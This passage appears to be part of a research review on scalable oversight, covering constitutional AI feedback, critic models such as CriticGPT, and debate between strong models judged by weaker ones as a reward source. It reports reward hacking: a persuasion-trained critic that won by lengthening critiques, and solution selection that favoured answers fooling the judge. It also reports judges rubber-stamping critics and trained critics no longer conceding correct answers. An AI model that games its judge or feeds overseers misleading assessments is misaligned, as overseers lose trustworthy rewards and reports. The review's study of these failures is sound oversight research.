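The reasoning also made the labels overconfident. It usually ended by naming the better answer, so the feedback model gave that answer a probability close to 1. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore forced every probability into the range 0.4 to 0.6, so that 0.98 became 0.6 and 0.03 became 0.4. This worked better than a range of 0.2 to 0.8, but it discarded most of the information about how close each choice was. The resulting assistant seemed slightly less harmful and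 slightly less helpful than one trained without the reasoning.

The feedback model wrote this reasoning for itself, so no second model could contest it. Bai and colleagues instead added variety by drawing a principle from the constitution at random for each label, as they had for each revision. They judged that this made the reward model notably more robust than using a single principle.

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes critics that follow a grading rubric, alongside a reward model trained on human comparisons. The critics need no additional human data, and developers can revise the rubric separately from training. Developers can also train a critic by rewarding it for persuading a judge. In the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, a critic trained this way wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time until the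 experimenters limited the critiques' length.

### Critics that help human raters

The best evidence for critiques comes from experiments in which a person reads them. They measured how often critics found real flaws and how often critics invented flaws, though the experiments used no constitution and the models are now old.

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by fine-tuning a model to imitate human-written critiques of a model's summaries. The same model also learned to write summaries, so the critic and the writer had the same knowledge.

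In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of texts they hadn't seen before. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques by the model. A third of the summaries came from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
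| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of labellers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The people who had planted the flaws judged which critiques were valid. Labellers wrote more critiques when they had help, and the share that were invalid hardly changed, which implies that the number of invalid critiques per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

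Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with recognition as models grew, so a large model may detect problems that it leaves out of its critiques. The lack of an objection from a critic is therefore weak evidence that an answer follows the constitution.

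Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-based critic called CriticGPT to review code. They used human ratings instead of imitation:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review.
2. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
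3. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug it contained.
4. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

Raters agreed with one another more often because the inserted bugs gave them something definite to check. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors also preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. That figure was 62.8% for bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, which were usually easier and which people had already caught once. Contractors preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone 60.4% of the time.

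CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT found about as many real problems as CriticGPT did alone. They invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than CriticGPT, because the contractors often deleted its comments, but more often than people working alone.

A critic that makes more claims will find more real bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

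$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \cdot \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. About three-quarters of its objections didn't lead to a much lower rating.

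The critiques didn't significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes for each pair and couldn't run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get a correct one, and they suspect that a single critique, made with far less computation, couldn't find the subtle errors in the incorrect ones.

Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better assistant, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, adds that the answers in the study were short and that supervising future agents will require help with long, complex tasks.

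The method of inserting flaws could be adapted to a constitution. A contractor could take an acceptable answer to the question about the partner's messages, add a sentence explaining how to hide the app, and record which principle it breaks. Critics would then have known breaches to find, but only ones the contractor already recognised. People may also disagree about whether an answer respects someone's privacy, whereas code can be run and tested.

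### Several models applying the same principles

Few experiments have used several models to apply written principles. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) came closest, giving copies of one model, Mixtral 8x22B, five safety policies and 5,000 mostly harmful prompts. The first copies worked out what the user wanted and wrote reasoning and an answer. Other copies then took turns correcting these until one copy agreed with the previous one or they reached the round limit. A final copy removed repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent reasoning.

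The baseline was a single pass by the same model. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, graded the results from 1 to 5. Deliberation raised the reasoning's faithfulness to the policies from 3.85 to 4.27, but the answers' faithfulness only from 4.85 to 4.91. The baseline answers were already close to the maximum score, so the extra critics mostly improved the explanations.

This comparison doesn't show that several critics are better than one, because the group used much more computation than the single pass. One copy revising its own work for the same number of rounds might have done as well. Kumarage and colleagues also report that models trained on the deliberated data became safer, but they compared them with untrained models and with models trained on safe answers without reasoning. A model trained on reasoning from a single pass would have been a more useful baseline. The experiment produced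 reasoning and answers, not preference labels.

Other work varies which models write the answers. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), several frontier models answer under constitutional prompts and a single judge compares the answers in pairs. *More is Less* (2025) trained models on safety preferences for 10,000 prompts and found that data from several models left them easier to attack than data from their own answers, ranked by a reward model. A likely reason is that a model learns better from answers that resemble its own. This result isn't evidence against using several critics, because the other models wrote answers but didn't judge them.

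Models that teach others to follow written policies are usually stronger than the models they teach. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones to reason about safety policies before answering. Its larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, so a weak model supervising a stronger one would start at a disadvantage.

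Li et al. came closest to testing this arrangement. Their weak labeller read a strong model's reasoning about written principles, but they didn't compare that reasoning with a critique from a separate model.

None of these experiments cleanly tests whether a second critic improves constitutional labels, or whether a weak model can apply a constitution to a stronger one. A clean test would use the same constitution, answers and amount of computation to compare a model's labels without a critique, after it reads its own critique, and after it reads another model's critique. It would also need correct labels, ideally from the people who wrote the constitution, because two models can agree on a reading that those people didn't intend.

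### The limits of a written principle

A critique can show that an answer breaks a written principle, but not that the principle is right or that the critic reads it as its authors meant. Suppose a parent asks how to see the messages on an eight-year-old's phone, and the assistant explains how to set up parental controls. A critic applying the privacy principle might object, as it did to the answer about the partner, even though the principle's authors may have been thinking only of adults. The critic would still be following the wording, and a more persuasive critic would only make the unintended reading harder to reject.

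Developers can find some of these problems by comparing the model's judgements with people's. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4, which labelled content according to a draft policy, explained why its labels differed from human ones, and suggested clearer wording. In the parental example, the disagreement would show that the principle doesn't mention children, but people would still have to decide whether to add an exception, and for what age. The method also depends on human labels, which constitutional feedback was meant to make less necessary, and it finds only the ambiguities that the chosen examples expose.

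Bai and colleagues read their assistants' answers and found that some assistants had become preachy. The original principles would have given an AI critic no basis for flagging that tone. The researchers rewrote principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They say that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and that a wider group of people should develop them in future.

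Later proposals try to find better sources for the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) grounds them in people's reasons and values, then applies them through the usual critique and revision. *Living constitutions* (2026) draws on political theory and constitutional law to propose that the people affected help write a constitution and keep revising it. It also asks who should maintain the document, and warns that a constitution that changes too easily stops being useful. Developers who rewrote a principle after every disagreement between AI critics and people could end up with one that only describes their latest decisions.

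## Using debate verdicts as AI feedback

When a critic's grade serves directly as the reward, nobody checks the critic. Debate can separate the two jobs: strong models supply the arguments, and a weaker model gives the verdict that becomes the reward. The debate changes the evidence and the model judge changes the labelling, so the scheme combines debate with AI feedback. It has four steps:

1. A strong model answers a question, for example by writing a program.
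2. Another copy of the strong model reviews the answer or argues against it, and the first copy may reply.
3. A weaker model reads the question, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct.
4. Developers use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The judge is weaker than the model being trained because developers may have no better judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that companies would naturally use one generation of models to judge the next. In the experiments by Sang and colleagues and by Lang and colleagues, a student learned from a fixed set of labels. With debate verdicts as feedback, the model collects new verdicts throughout training, so it can also learn what fools the judge. The scheme therefore depends on debate making the verdicts more accurate, and most of the experiments have measured whether it does.

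### Hidden texts and visible answers

Debate's clearest early gains came in tests where the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the text was a story, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges, compared with seeing only the question and the two possible answers. Stories in this kind of test are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

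When a judge can't read the story, a genuine quote gives it a fact it could not otherwise have had. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the story, so part of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than reasoning better about it. A judge that rewards a model's work is usually in this less favourable position, because it can see a whole program, for example, but can't tell whether it works.

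In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

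Both studies used existing models without training them to debate, although debate is meant to be a training method. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves on questions about stories the judge could not see. Model judges became more accurate when judging the trained debaters, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had not produced a significant gain. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, to persuade a judge had no such effect, which fits the idea that an opponent is what ties persuasion to the truth. However, Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, which were wrong half the time, and measured the judge's accuracy, so the study doesn't show that training made the models better at answering questions themselves.

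### A critic that can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal (May 2026), tests whether debate gives a judge better reward labels when nothing is hidden. In its "proposer-critic" format, a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. They then speak in two rounds, both at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech before finishing its own. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

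The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This is fairer than the older kind of consultancy because the proposer argues for an answer it chose. The researchers also ran a version of each format without the later speeches. The judge then sees only the proposed solution in consultancy, which is close to ordinary AI feedback, and the solution plus the critic's first statement in debate.

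The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, scored with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A computer can check the answers to both kinds of task, so they knew which verdicts were right.

### Measuring the judge with macro-F1

Accuracy can flatter a judge that approves too much. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%, yet its verdicts contain no information. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which weights the two kinds of solution equally. The F1 score for correct solutions is

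$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong solutions it approves, and *FN* the number of correct solutions it rejects. The F1 score for wrong solutions uses the same formula with the roles swapped, so that *TP* becomes the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

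The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A judge that approves 45 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 25 of the 40 wrong ones also has an F1 of 0.75 for correct solutions, but its F1 for wrong ones is 0.625, so its macro-F1 is 0.69. The macro-F1 scores below are multiplied by 100, and gains are in points on that scale.

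### Five pairs of models

Each experiment paired strong debaters with a weaker judge from the same developer. The table gives the share of problems each model solved without help and the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
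| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points. The sizes of the two puzzle gains are also uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pair's gain runs from 6.1 to 22.7 points.

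Debate's 14-point gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. Under consultancy, this seems to have led the 35B judge to reject correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 and debate's from 83.3 to 84.7. This reduced debate's gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

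In all three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful in training because approving a bad solution teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. Opus 4.5 was unusual because it started out too strict, often rejecting solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Its approval of correct solutions rose by 33.3 points when it read the critic's first statement.

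Leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference. On the successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A second independent consultant didn't help on the two Qwen pairs tested, and it made the 4B judge worse, so the benefit for the larger pair came from the critic and not just from more text or computation. So for labelling, the useful version that takes the least computation is one answer, one critique and one verdict.

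### When the critic helps

The researchers explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

For the first condition, they compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairs. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair, so those judges could gain almost nothing from it. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough for success.

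For the second condition, they reviewed a sample of transcripts and counted how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairs it did so 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time under the two forms of consultancy but only 16% to 31% with a critic. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% under consultancy to 25–53% with a critic.

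Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters without the other. The researchers call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis.

Other results cast doubt on the second condition. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. A judge that carefully checked every claim should sometimes have caught the critic's mistakes and done better than the critic. In the June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Some of the drop may come from question difficulty, since a good critic tends to be wrong on the hardest questions.

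If the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, the label is about as accurate as the strong model's own opinion of the answer. The weak judge then adds little accuracy and is included for the sake of trust. But a judge that usually accepts a mistaken critic's view gives limited protection against a dishonest critic.

In a further experiment, the 122B model, which was also the debater, replaced the 35B judge. The score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while debate stayed at about 83.5, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate therefore worked largely as a substitute for a stronger judge, so it is most useful when developers have no strong judge they trust.

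### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The May paper left out mathematics because checking the final answer can miss what happened in the argument. In one trial debate, a proposer gave the wrong answer, 300, to a problem about sharing sweets among 25 students, and the critic endorsed the reasoning and the arithmetic. In another, the answer was correct, but the critic accepted the central step without checking it.

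Coding tests can mislead too. In an earlier experiment on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges appeared to approve wrong programs 90% of the time with debate and 30% of the time when they saw only the program. The researchers attributed this to errors in the benchmark and found possible problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name, which a file system can't store together. They dropped the original benchmark from the main experiments, which is reasonable if they are right about the errors, but this also removed the data on which debate had looked worst.

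The June update by Elasky and colleagues adds three sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and judge, and its last column gives debate's gain over consultancy in ordinary accuracy.

| Task and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | +10.8 |
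| Puzzles, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | +10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | +1.3 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | +0.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | +2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 | +5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 | +1.5 |

Debate does better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, including two of the three in mathematics. But consultancy was harmful in mathematics, where the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Judges that saw only the solution did 7 to 11 points better than judges that also read the defence. Compared with solution-only judging, full debate gained 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair, but lost 0.4 for gpt-oss and 5.0 for the smaller Qwen pair. This comparison is more relevant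 for deciding whether to add a debate, since ordinary AI feedback shows the judge only the solution. On code and puzzles, the choice of baseline matters much less, and the three large gains remain.

Julian Michael, who worked on the self-play experiment, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. If two judges guess at random, the one that approves half the solutions scores higher than the one that approves 90%, so debate could appear to help just by making a judge approve fewer solutions. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same approval rates as the actual judges would have scored 49.8 with debate and 48.7 with consultancy. The gap of about one point is much smaller than the 14 points they observed.

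The accuracy column shows that the size of the effect still depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, debate raised macro-F1 by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 2.5. Macro-F1 gives wrong and correct solutions equal weight, even where wrong solutions are scarce. That suits a developer worried about rewarding bad answers, but most of the judge's verdicts would be the same with or without debate.

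Michael also said that if the critic is free to agree, the setup is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. This objection matters most in training, where a critic's incentives can change its behaviour.

### Training a model on the verdicts

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did not train a model on their labels, so their results can't show whether better labels produce a better model. Generating many answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest approximates training and takes less compute. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in 2026 with 28 questions in coding, formal proofs and ARC puzzles. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution.

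On the coding questions, choosing the solution that the judge alone scored highest lowered accuracy, because this favoured answers that fooled the judge. Adding a critic reversed the drop. Also choosing the most effective critiques, to imitate training the critic, made no measurable difference. This agrees with the finding that a single ordinary critique provides most of the benefit, but 28 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. Picking from existing samples also can't reproduce tricks that a model would learn only over a long training run.

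Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) reports actual reinforcement learning with rewards based on debate verdicts. The strong model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six were favourable, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

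| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between plain AI feedback and training on correct answers. This figure isn't comparable with most PGR values, which are measured from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that baseline, plain AI feedback recovered about 56% of the gap to training on correct answers, and debate about 76%.

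Debate's peak accuracy was only two points higher than plain AI feedback's, but debate kept most of its gain as training continued, while plain AI feedback lost accuracy. This stability matters more than the two points because developers without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. The comparison pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, and only one run used correct answers. The statistics also treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates their certainty.

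Training made the critic less willing to concede, which bears on Michael's objection. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward rose whenever the proposer's fell, and by late training it rarely conceded under any prompt. A critic that can freely agree may therefore be realistic for labelling, but it won't keep agreeing freely if it is trained with opposed rewards. Elasky and colleagues plan to give neither model a reward when the two agree, and to penalise both if they agree on a wrong answer.

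### The same debates with human judges

People and models can respond very differently to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), the researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. The study recruited 507 people, each of whom took part in one condition. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

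| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people and one of the models shown, but it lowered the accuracy of the three small open models. Gemma, one of the three, fell from 72% to slightly below chance, so the false arguments evidently persuaded it more than the true ones.

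The human percentages are consistent with a group of about 90 people, with about 15 more of them right after the debate than before. People who read a consultancy ended nearly nine points below the debate group, but with 80 to 90 people in each group, the sampling error of that difference is about 7.6 points. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so the comparison depends on how much weight readers give to the change within each group.

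More confident people were right more often. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the case, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers who train on debate verdicts could discard low-confidence labels, as Radhakrishnan suggested for critiques, although a threshold of 85 would leave little more than a quarter of the labels. Voting also helped. Small groups of people who voted after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% before it.

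### Weak models as stand-ins for people

The October study suggests that using a weak model in place of a human supervisor can lead to the wrong conclusion about debate, but the model judges began near 85%, which left them little room to improve, while the human judges began below 50%. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data.

The researchers tried to remove this difference by instructing the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Under these conditions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one point each, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5 points. So two of the five models responded somewhat as people did. But being told to hold a belief isn't the same as being mistaken. The prompt told models both to answer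 from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some of the results may reflect which instruction a model followed.

A model appears to be a better stand-in for a person when the supervisor's disadvantage is not having a text. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, neither people nor models could read the story, and both gained 28 points. When the disadvantage is limited knowledge or skill, there is no reason to expect equal gains, because people and models know different things.

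A single scale of ability also doesn't predict who benefits. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggested that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. That could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models all did worse, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability and the small models too far below it. But people were presumably the furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics, and they gained the most.

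Gains with model judges may also not carry over to people. The judges in the proposer-critic experiments came from the same model families as their critics and often followed the critics. On competition programming, a critic raised the Qwen judge's score by 14 points, but McAleese and colleagues' older critic did not significantly help experienced programmers with similar problems.

Tests with model judges are direct evidence about AI feedback, because a model also does the judging in practice. These tests favour debate only for some judges and tasks. When model judges stand in for human supervisors, researchers could check them by having people judge a sample of the same transcripts. The researchers would need to record each group's accuracy before the debate, since most of the apparent disagreement between people and models in the October study depends on their starting accuracy.

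## Whether a combination beats its best single part

Debate can make a weak judge's labels more accurate, and a change in training can help a student avoid copying the mistakes in its labels. To learn whether the two together beat the better one alone, a developer would need results from the same experiment for neither method, each method alone, and both. No known study reports all four for debate. The highest scores in weak-to-strong training come from methods that don't use debate, developed in an automated research project at Anthropic.

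### Four results from one experiment

The experiment crosses two choices: how to make the labels, and how to train the student on them.

| | Plain fine-tuning | Improved training, such as a confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without debate | *P* | *T* |
| Labels with debate | *D* | *B* |

Each letter stands for the student's accuracy on the same test. Two numbers sum up the outcome:

$$\text{gain over the best part} = B - \max(D, T)$$

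$$\text{interaction} = (B-P) - (D-P) - (T-P) = B - D - T + P$$

A developer deciding whether to use both methods needs to know how much the combination improves on the better method alone. The interaction is the improvement from using both methods minus the sum of the improvements from using each alone. It shows whether the methods help or hinder each other.

Suppose a student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The supervisor has a misconception about acids, which makes the student miss five questions. Adding debate exposes the misconception and corrects the labels, so the student gets 85. Adding the confidence loss instead lets the student keep its own view of acids, which recovers four of the five questions, so it gets 84. With both, the student gets 85, the same as with debate alone, because debate has already removed the mistakes that the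 loss would have overridden.

The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show how the two measures can come apart.

| Invented case | *P* | *T* | *D* | *B* | Gain over the best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix the same mistakes | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 0 | −4 |
| They fix some of the same mistakes | 80 | 84 | 85 | 87 | +2 | −2 |
| Each makes the other work better | 80 | 84 | 85 | 91 | +6 | +2 |
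| The loss does harm, and debate reduces the harm | 80 | 76 | 81 | 79 | −2 | +2 |

The sign of the interaction does not determine whether a combination is worth using. A small negative interaction is normal when accuracy is high. If each method independently removes a fifth of the student's 20 mistakes, each leaves 16 and the pair leaves 12.8. The pair removes 7.2 mistakes, while the separate reductions add up to 8, so the interaction is −0.8 points even though neither method interferes with the other.

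### What the four cells must share

The cells need the same amount of computation, because otherwise a gain from debate might come only from the extra computation. Debate requires the strong model to write arguments for every question. The cells without debate could use that much computation for more weak supervisors or several students.

The methods being compared also need equal access to correct labels. Researchers use these labels to train the weak supervisor and to choose the weight of the confidence loss, the number of weak models or when to stop training. A more carefully tuned method will look better for that reason alone.

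In the theoretical paper *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that choosing between weak supervisors requires some correct labels. They construct two situations that differ only in what the correct answers are. The supervisors make the same predictions in both, and the students trained on them behave the same way. Yet the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two situations, however much of it there is, but a limited set of correct labels can. The number of labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

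Li and Cai also explain why researchers should measure the student in every cell, not only the labels. A student inherits the supervisor's mistakes that it can represent and filters out others. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If debate corrected only mistakes the student would have filtered out anyway, it would improve the labels but not the student. Their proofs cover simple linear students, not ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, so they show what can happen but not how often.

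PGR also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the plain student scores 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. Suppose debate then raises the supervisor to 78% and the student to 83%. Measured from the original supervisor, the PGR rises to 13/20, or 0.65. Measured from the assisted supervisor, it falls to 5/12, or 0.42. Li and Cai distinguish three tests that such figures can conflate, and a student that passes one may fail another. The tests are whether the student beats the labels it trained on, whether it beats the best single supervisor, and whether it matches a student trained on correct labels.

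Finally, each cell needs several training runs with different random seeds, and a large test set. If the four cells' errors are independent, then with 2,000 test questions and accuracy near 92%, the interaction has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, twice that of a single cell. Detecting an interaction of one point would then take about 12,000 questions. Testing every student on the same questions lowers this number, because the students will miss many of the same ones, but variation between training runs raises it.

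### Three of the four cells on SciQ

Lang and colleagues' experiment on the SciQ science questions gives three of the four numbers:

| | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without debate | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Labels from four weak models, each with its own debates | 92.6% | Not reported |

Lang and colleagues compared their method with the confidence loss as a competing approach, so they had no reason to combine the two. They suggest that the loss did little because the supervisor and the student were close in size.

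If the effects added, the combination would score 92.5%, slightly below debate alone. We could expect it to reach at most the strong ceiling of 93.4%, which is 0.8 points above debate alone, or 16 questions in a test of 2,000. The largest possible interaction would be 0.9 points, less than the sampling error worked out above. Testing the combination with these two models would therefore tell us very little.

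Lang and colleagues used code that Burns and colleagues published with a note that it reproduces their paper's general pattern "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". But Lang and colleagues used a student only twice the size of its supervisor, and they give one figure for each method.

A wider gap between supervisor and model would leave more room for a combination to show a benefit, but it would favour the confidence loss over debate, which needs a supervisor able to follow the arguments. The best gap for testing the pair is probably intermediate, and nobody has looked for it.

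Sang and colleagues can't fill the cell either, because their debate procedure changed only the labels and so provides only *P* and *D*.

### Studies that come close to the missing cell

*Explanation, Debate, Align* proposes combining all three methods. The strong model trains on the weak model's decisions, and a judge compares the two models' explanations and gives a score that is higher when the strong model's is better. But the paper's formula adds this score to a total that training minimizes, so following it literally would push the strong model towards worse explanations.

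The paper's results don't test debate. Its component test removes the confidence loss, a chain of intermediate models and an extra round of pretraining one at a time, which gives accuracies of 82%, 80% and 85% respectively, but it never varies whether debate is used. The table has no score for the full system to compare these with. The caption lists the loss and the extra pretraining as the most important parts, but accuracy was lowest without the chain. The paper also reports the same rise in median PGR that Burns and colleagues had reported for the confidence loss. The paper is too weak a source to fill the cell.

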